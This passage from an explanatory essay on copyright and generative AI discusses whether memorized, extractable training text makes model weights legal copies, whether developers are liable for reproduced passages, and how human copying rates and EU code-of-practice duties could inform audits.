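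The EU's highest court may not resolve the issue soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November to reject the questions about training as inadmissible. Szpunar saw nothing to suggest that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The opinion does discuss the trained model, but Szpunar calls that part hypothetical, and some of its views are provisional.

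### How easily a work must come out

Scholars disagree about what extraction proves. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model is a copy of anything it has memorized, provided the probability of extracting the text is high enough to rule out coincidence. They illustrate this with a "probabilistic jukebox", which still has a record inside even if it plays that record only one time in ten when requested.

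Haviv and colleagues object that courts have cared more about whether people can retrieve a work than about whether the information exists somewhere. Anyone can open a PDF with standard software. An encrypted PDF contains just as much information, but if nobody has the key, it is arguably not a copy. They think extraction is more like recovering a deleted file than opening an ordinary one, because it takes effort and prior knowledge. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by entering other passages from the book.

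They also compare extraction with experiments in which researchers use a brain scan to reconstruct what a person has seen. The scan must contain information about the image, but that doesn't mean the brain holds a copy. The reconstruction program has learned what natural images look like and fills in whatever the scan leaves out.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, reply that the analogy misdescribes extraction. In the brain experiments, a separate program produces the image, whereas in extraction the tested model itself produces the text. Properly designed tests also rule out the prompt as the source, as the comparisons with unseen books did. This is a good answer to the claim that extraction doesn't show what the weights contain. But it doesn't answer the point about the encrypted file, because the weights could contain a work's information without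 being a legal copy of it.

A closer human parallel is the test in which JB heard two lines of *Paradise Lost* and continued the poem. He produced the words himself, and he would have passed most tests of how easily someone can retrieve a text. Yet nobody would call his brain an infringing copy if the poem were still in copyright. American law defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed, but people don't apply that definition to one another. The human comparison can't show that a model isn't a copy, because the law's treatment of JB doesn't depend on how much he remembers.

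American courts have not yet decided the question, but Lemley and Cooper expect them to ask how easy it is to extract the work from the model. They argue that the law's wording helps little. Read literally, the law treats a work as fixed only if its author authorized the copy, so no unauthorized copy could infringe. Courts ignore this reading, but they will have to look to the law's purpose and to older technologies for guidance.

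A compressed photograph is a useful comparison because it counts as a copy despite losing detail and gives the same picture every time. At the other extreme, Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but only if the user types it in. Some video games generate new planets by a partly random process when a player arrives, and Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say those planets were not already in the game. They apply this reasoning to three groups of works.

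| How the work comes out | Example | Does the model contain a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Easily, with the same result each time | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| Only after hundreds or thousands of varied attempts | Works the model has memorized less strongly | Probably not |
| Not at all, even after thousands of attempts | *Sandman Slim* | No |

The middle group is the hardest. If one attempt in a thousand produces the original, the model doesn't seem to have stored the other 999 answers, so it would be odd to say it has stored the infringing one. But Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the original may be far more probable than any other single answer. A program that looks for the most probable continuation might then find it every time. So how easy a work is to extract can depend on how someone runs the model, even when the weights are the same.

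The number of attempts that a court would accept also matters. Someone needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of extracting a passage at least once if each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 29 if the chance is 10 percent, and 5 if it is 50 percent. Nearly all of *Harry Potter* would count as easy to extract from Llama 3.1 70B if a court accepted 3,000 attempts, but less than half would if it accepted only 5.

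Better extraction methods could also change the answer. A developer might release a model that apparently contains no copy of a book, then learn a year later that a new method easily extracts the book. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the question needs separate evidence for each model and each work. Cooper also co-wrote the essay with Grimmelmann, and Lemley formerly represented AI companies in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

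If a court found that a model contains copies of books, its developer would face consequences that no human reader faces. Everyone who downloads an open model would make another copy of those books, so developers who share their weights could owe more than those who keep them private. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for this difference. A court could also order the developer to destroy the model, whereas no court could order Harrison to forget "He's So Fine", even though he had to pay for copying it. Removing a single work from the weights is very difficult, so the developer might have to train a new model from scratch.

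### Applying the doctrine of unconscious copying to developers

The comparison with people can also increase developers' liability. American courts hold people liable for unconscious copying because they have still used someone else's work. If a model is like a human author, the same rule should apply when it reproduces a protected passage, even though nobody at the company intended it to. Anyone who defends training by comparing it to human reading would then also have to accept that developers are liable for unintentional copying in a model's output.

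Access would often be easier to prove for a model than in the human cases. The Isley Brothers had to rely on what disc jockeys might have played when Michael Bolton was a teenager, whereas a court can order a developer to produce its training data. The data may not include the work itself, since a model can learn a passage from websites that quote it, as Phi 4 seems to have done, but that would still be indirect copying.

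A developer could still argue that the model came up with the passage independently. This is plausible for a short or conventional phrase but not for a thousand characters of distinctive prose. The developer could test the claim by training a second model without the work, whereas Harrison had no way to show what he would have written if he had never heard the earlier song.

Lack of intent can reduce what a copier has to pay. Harrison apparently had no idea that he was copying anything, whereas developers know from published research that their model will probably repeat some passages, especially those duplicated many times in the training data, even if they don't know which ones. An author could argue that a company that knew this and took no precautions deserves less leniency than a songwriter who copied unknowingly.

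Fair use could still protect the developer at some steps. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* concerned copying for training, and neither decision protects a developer whose model gives users a substantial part of a protected book. Lemley and Cooper note that a copy inside the model might also be fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks the case for fair use in training may be stronger if the developer effectively prevents the model from producing copyrighted works, because the model is then less able to serve the originals' purpose. A filter can therefore help the developer defend the training as well as prevent infringing answers.

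The songwriter cases have no clear counterpart to the chatbot's user, because Harrison and Billy Preston made the song themselves, whereas a chatbot answers someone's request. American courts usually require a deliberate act before they hold someone directly liable for a copy. In 1995, a court held that automatically making temporary copies of users' posts was not enough to make the internet provider Netcom an infringer. In a later case about Cablevision's remote video recorder, a court held that subscribers made the copies when they chose which programmes to record. Haviv and colleagues use both cases to argue that extraction doesn't by itself make the developer a copier.

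This argument is strongest when the user asks for the lyrics of a named song or supplies half of a passage. It is much weaker for non-adversarial reproduction. Someone who asks for an article about black holes has not selected the Wikipedia paragraph that the model reproduces in the way a Cablevision subscriber selected a particular programme, and may not even know that the paragraph exists.

European courts have already held developers responsible for some outputs. The Munich court attributed the lyrics to OpenAI rather than to the users who entered the simple prompts. In the London case, Getty partly succeeded in a separate trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion had produced images with Getty's watermark. Mondaq reports that the judge held Stability responsible, rather than the user, because Stability controlled the training data. Trade mark law has different rules from copyright, so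 this ruling only indirectly supports holding developers liable for copied text.

A user who publishes the answer may also be liable. Unlike Harrison, this user may never have encountered the original, so searching their memory would not help. They would have to check the text against existing works.

### What a human benchmark would change

A low copying rate would not excuse a particular copy. A developer can't defend a copied chapter by showing that people copy as often as the model does, just as Harrison could not have defended "My Sweet Lord" by showing that the rest of his songs were original. A human baseline would be more useful for deciding what an audit should measure and how much a developer should do to prevent copying.

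Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from research done for another purpose. Carlini (2025), who led some of the first extraction studies, explains that they were about privacy and security, such as whether an attacker could recover patients' records from a hospital's model. In that context, one successful attack is enough to show a danger. Lawyers on both sides now cite these studies in copyright cases, although the studies don't measure how often ordinary users receive copied text.

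Haviv and colleagues propose that auditors should check whether a model's output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. Writers who have never seen the work could help answer the last question by showing which matches arise without copying. Auditors could also search human and model texts with the same program to learn how often it flags ordinary writing.

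Such results could help a regulator set a threshold for match length. Fifty characters is too short, because many human texts contain matches of that length. A better threshold would be a length that matches in human writing rarely reach except through quotation or plagiarism. Finding it would require data on how often longer matches occur in human writing.

A rule that models must copy "no more than people" would be strict about exact wording, because people rarely seem to reproduce long passages by accident. It would be much more lenient about ideas, which participants in laboratory experiments repeated quite often.

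The European Union has the most developed duties so far. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance. Providers that sign its copyright chapter commit to five things:

- They write and follow a copyright policy.
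- They collect only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web.
- They respect machine-readable signals by which owners refuse permission.
- They take steps to prevent infringing outputs.
- They give copyright owners a contact and a way to complain.

The commitment on outputs comes closest to using a benchmark. Providers promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms. The chapter doesn't specify a copying rate, a match length or a test. A provider could use a human baseline as evidence that its safeguards are proportionate, especially if its model produced no more long matches than supervised writers. A copyright owner could reply that a model used by millions of people needs stronger safeguards than a single writer.

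The chapter covers how developers obtain works and what their models produce, much as the law does for readers, but it doesn't settle whether the weights are a copy. The Munich ruling would impose a further duty if it survives the appeal. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court recognized that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests they may need filters, licences or retraining. A filter could stop the lyrics from reaching users, but the weights would still contain them, so a model could infringe under this ruling even if its output never copied more than a person does.

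The complaints that providers receive under the code, like court cases about songs, include only the copies that owners discover, so they can't be used to calculate a copying rate. To produce a rate comparable with a human one, a provider would need to search a sample of its answers for copies and publish its method.
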